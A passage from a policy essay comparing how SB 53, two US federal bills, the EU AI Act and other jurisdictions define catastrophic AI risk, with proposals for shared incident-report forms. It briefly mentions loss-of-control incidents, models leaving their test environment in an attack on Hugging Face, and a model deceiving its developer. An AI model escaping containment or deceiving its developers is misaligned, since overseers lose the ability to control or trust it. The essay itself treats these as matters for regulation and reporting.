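The model would add 5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.005 such attacks per year, or one every 200 years. That is 25 times the limit, so the developer would need safeguards that removed at least 96% of the added risk. Removing only 90% would leave it at 2.5 times the limit. None of the existing definitions shows as clearly whether a developer's safeguards are enough.

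But the answer depends on the estimates. If one group tried every five years, instead of five groups every year, the same model would be exactly at the limit without any safeguards. Aircraft engineers can draw on millions of hours of flight records, but nobody has comparable data on terrorists who use AI. Regulators would also have to divide the limit between companies, because ten models that each added an annual risk of 1 in 5,000 would together add about 1 in 500.

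Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a sensible compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would use probability limits to help set their capability thresholds, but would not yet rely on them directly when deciding whether to release a model. Governments could similarly agree on how much risk is tolerable, then leave specialists to translate that into tests.

### The federal bills

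Congress could impose one definition on the whole US. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. On 23 July they introduced its rules on frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Both the draft and the bill use the states' figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but they differ from California's law, and from each other, in other ways.

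| | California's SB 53 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-incident rule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons pathway | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The same | The same, plus cyber weapons |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable | Always reportable |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in a year | The same | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
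| State laws | Not applicable | Suspends those on AI development for three years | Blocks state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no time limit |

The June draft would let a regulator add up the five thefts of $300 million each, because it omits the words "single incident". It also omits "materially contribute" and requires only that the harm be "a result of" the model's conduct. The July bill restored both conditions.

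Adding cyber weapons would partly close the gap for human hackers. If a model helped people write malware that could cause $3 billion in damage, the danger would count even though people directed the attack, provided the help was not publicly available. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a developer could argue that a tool for breaking into one bank isn't one, however much money thieves could take.

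The bill's reporting rules are also broader than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control, or any theft of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. The rules would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since the models had left their test environment. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control" either.

Beyond disclosure, the bill would have licensed private verifiers judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were good enough for a model's benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking account of the probability and size of both. This resembles the nuclear approach but sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. One verifier could accept a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe from a model it expected to cure several cancers, while another could refuse a model with a 1 in 50,000 chance.

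The bill would also use catastrophic risk as the trigger for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the first order could last up to 45 days. The bill defines such a risk only as one that is "present or impending". That trigger would be as hard to apply in an emergency as SB 53's definition.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's best, only Congress could extend the bill's rules to it. The European Commission could designate such a model as posing systemic risk without new legislation.

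### What would happen to the state laws

The June draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

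Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter opposing the suspension. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on state law and stronger federal powers.

The FRONTIER Act's clause on state laws covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The clause seems to cover laws already in effect, because it bars enforcement as well as adoption, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the three states' frontier laws as its targets. California could still argue that its existing duties are not new.

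LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan changed course. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she published a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

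*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Trahan would have to reintroduce her bill if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. President Trump could also veto it, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto alone.

The new version would make a single American definition less likely, because states could keep or write broader ones. It would also raise the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) poses. Suppose a state covered more disasters by lowering the casualty threshold from 50 to 20, but gave developers 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours. A court could compare the two laws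 one provision at a time, but the state might then end up with a mixture of rules that no legislature had chosen.

### International efforts

International standards might bring the laws closer together without changing their definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks but doesn't specify which risks are catastrophic. A standard test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would be more useful. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use international standards. In the EU, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act, whereas following the Code of Practice doesn't create that presumption. Developers could therefore use the same test under both laws if European standards bodies adopted it.

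Governments have issued political statements faster than they have set standards. On 21 September 2026, Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call, begun by the leaders of Finland and Norway, for control of frontier AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026). The call shows that governments want common safeguards, but officials still have to decide what those safeguards should cover.

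Australia may soon have to make that decision too. It created an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee the design of national standards. After the breach of the Medicare portal, the prime minister set up a task force to look for gaps in the law, and Information Age reported in November that the government was planning a crackdown. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University wants companies to tell the government within 72 hours when a model enters its systems without permission. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and reported it on 10 September, so this rule would have required it to report at least a week earlier.

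Hussain's proposal would fit the Medicare case much better than the states' formula, since the breach did no known harm. But it also shows that definitions multiply because governments tend to write rules about the accident they have just had. Australia would have a rule about access to government systems, while California is considering one about loss of control.

The best evidence on other countries comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define middle powers as places with influence over AI but no developer of a frontier model. The 20 jurisdictions include the EU, which is by far the strictest. They read the original laws, guidance and strategies, and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no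 provisions, so that readers would not mistake this for missing research.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least effect. The percentages can mislead, because a minor filing rule counts as much as a ban.

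These findings make a single definition look easier to adopt but less valuable. Most of the jurisdictions have no binding definition of general-purpose AI to give up, so they could adopt a common one fairly easily. But it would change little where no duty depends on it. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of their own gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

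### The case for one definition

The best argument for a common definition is that it would make incident reports comparable. If the AI Office received 40 reports in a year and California received five, nobody could tell from the totals whether European users faced more danger or the EU's definition covered more events. Because these accidents are rare, regulators need to learn from all the cases together, and categories that don't match make that harder.

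A common definition should also cut costs. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws of every kind would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate has very little bearing on definitions of catastrophic risk. The saving for frontier developers would be much smaller, particularly in the US, where the three states already share nearly all their wording.

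*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, who warns that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and may lead some services to leave a state. But the frontier laws hardly affect small businesses, since few could pay to train a model with 10^26 operations. His point applies more to other AI laws, such as those on age verification.

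Whether a common definition would leave fewer gaps depends on which one governments chose. If every jurisdiction adopted the states' formula, the gaps between them would disappear, but the EU's duty to assess human-directed hacking would too.

### The case against

The laws use their definitions for different purposes. The EU's definition helps to classify models, so it needs to be flexible enough to keep up with technology. The FRONTIER Act's definition could determine whether the government shuts a model down, and one as broad as the EU needs would be dangerously vague for that purpose.

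Differences between the laws have also helped legislators learn. CSIS describes the states as test beds for a federal law, and the text of the FRONTIER Act supports this. Its definition comes from California, its 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and its annual audit repeats much of the Illinois act, including the rule that a company may stop auditors from taking notes. If Congress had set a national standard in 2025, it would have had no Illinois audit to copy.

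Yet Fiefia also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This division of work is reasonable, because a state can test its own rules for chatbots that talk to children without affecting other states, but a pathogen released in Utah would spread beyond its borders.

The most serious objection to a common definition is that governments tend to agree on whatever the least willing of them will accept. New York gave up its ban on releasing dangerous models when it adopted California's text. In a negotiation over which risks to include, the EU and the US would probably drop manipulation first. A common definition would also be hard to correct. California can lower its threshold by passing a bill, whereas amending an international agreement could take years and would need the consent of every government that joined.

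### Separate terms, shared reports

Even without a common definition, regulators could get most of the benefit of comparable reports if developers recorded the same facts about each incident. A company would fill in one form, and each regulator would apply its own law to the answers.

| Fact on the form | Question under EU rules | Question under the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries, listed separately | Did anyone die or suffer serious harm? | Were there more than 50 in total? |
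| Stolen money, physical damage and lost business, listed separately | Was there serious harm to property? | Did property losses exceed $1 billion? |
| What people did at each stage | What was the chain of events? | Was there meaningful human oversight? |
| Time, target and method of each attack | Did the model's involvement lead to a serious breach? | Was it a single incident? |
| Training compute and release status | Do the systemic-risk duties cover the model? | Did training use more than 10^26 operations? |

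The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, could be the starting point. It covers all kinds of AI, so a form for frontier models would need extra questions, such as whether the model left its test environment.

Regulators could also publish a table of equivalents to show companies where the duties overlap. A death after a loss of control is probably reportable in both the EU and California. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company probably has to report the theft only in the EU. If a model deceives its developer without breaching any system, only California's rules clearly apply. Because the table would be guidance rather than law, a court could disagree with it.

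Sharing the reports is harder because many are confidential. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if an arrangement with them protects it adequately. The Commission could therefore make such an arrangement with the British government or an American agency.

California might not be able to share incident reports in return. SB 53 lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. The legislature could add them, or developers could give permission in each case. The US Constitution also restricts agreements between states and foreign governments, but in 2020 a federal court upheld California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon permit markets. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commission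 could deal with a single office in the Department of Commerce instead.

The EU and the US rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, but each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. AI regulators could likewise accept each other's test results while applying their own definitions. An Illinois audit could not replace an EU evaluation, because the audit checks only compliance. But if the British AI Security Institute had measured how much a model helps novices with a pathogen, the AI Office would not need to start again.

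Smaller countries would gain the most from accepting each other's tests. Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$30 million for four years, while its British counterpart has about A$120 million a year. But a developer could take its model to the least demanding tester, so a regulator that accepts foreign results should keep the right to repeat the test.
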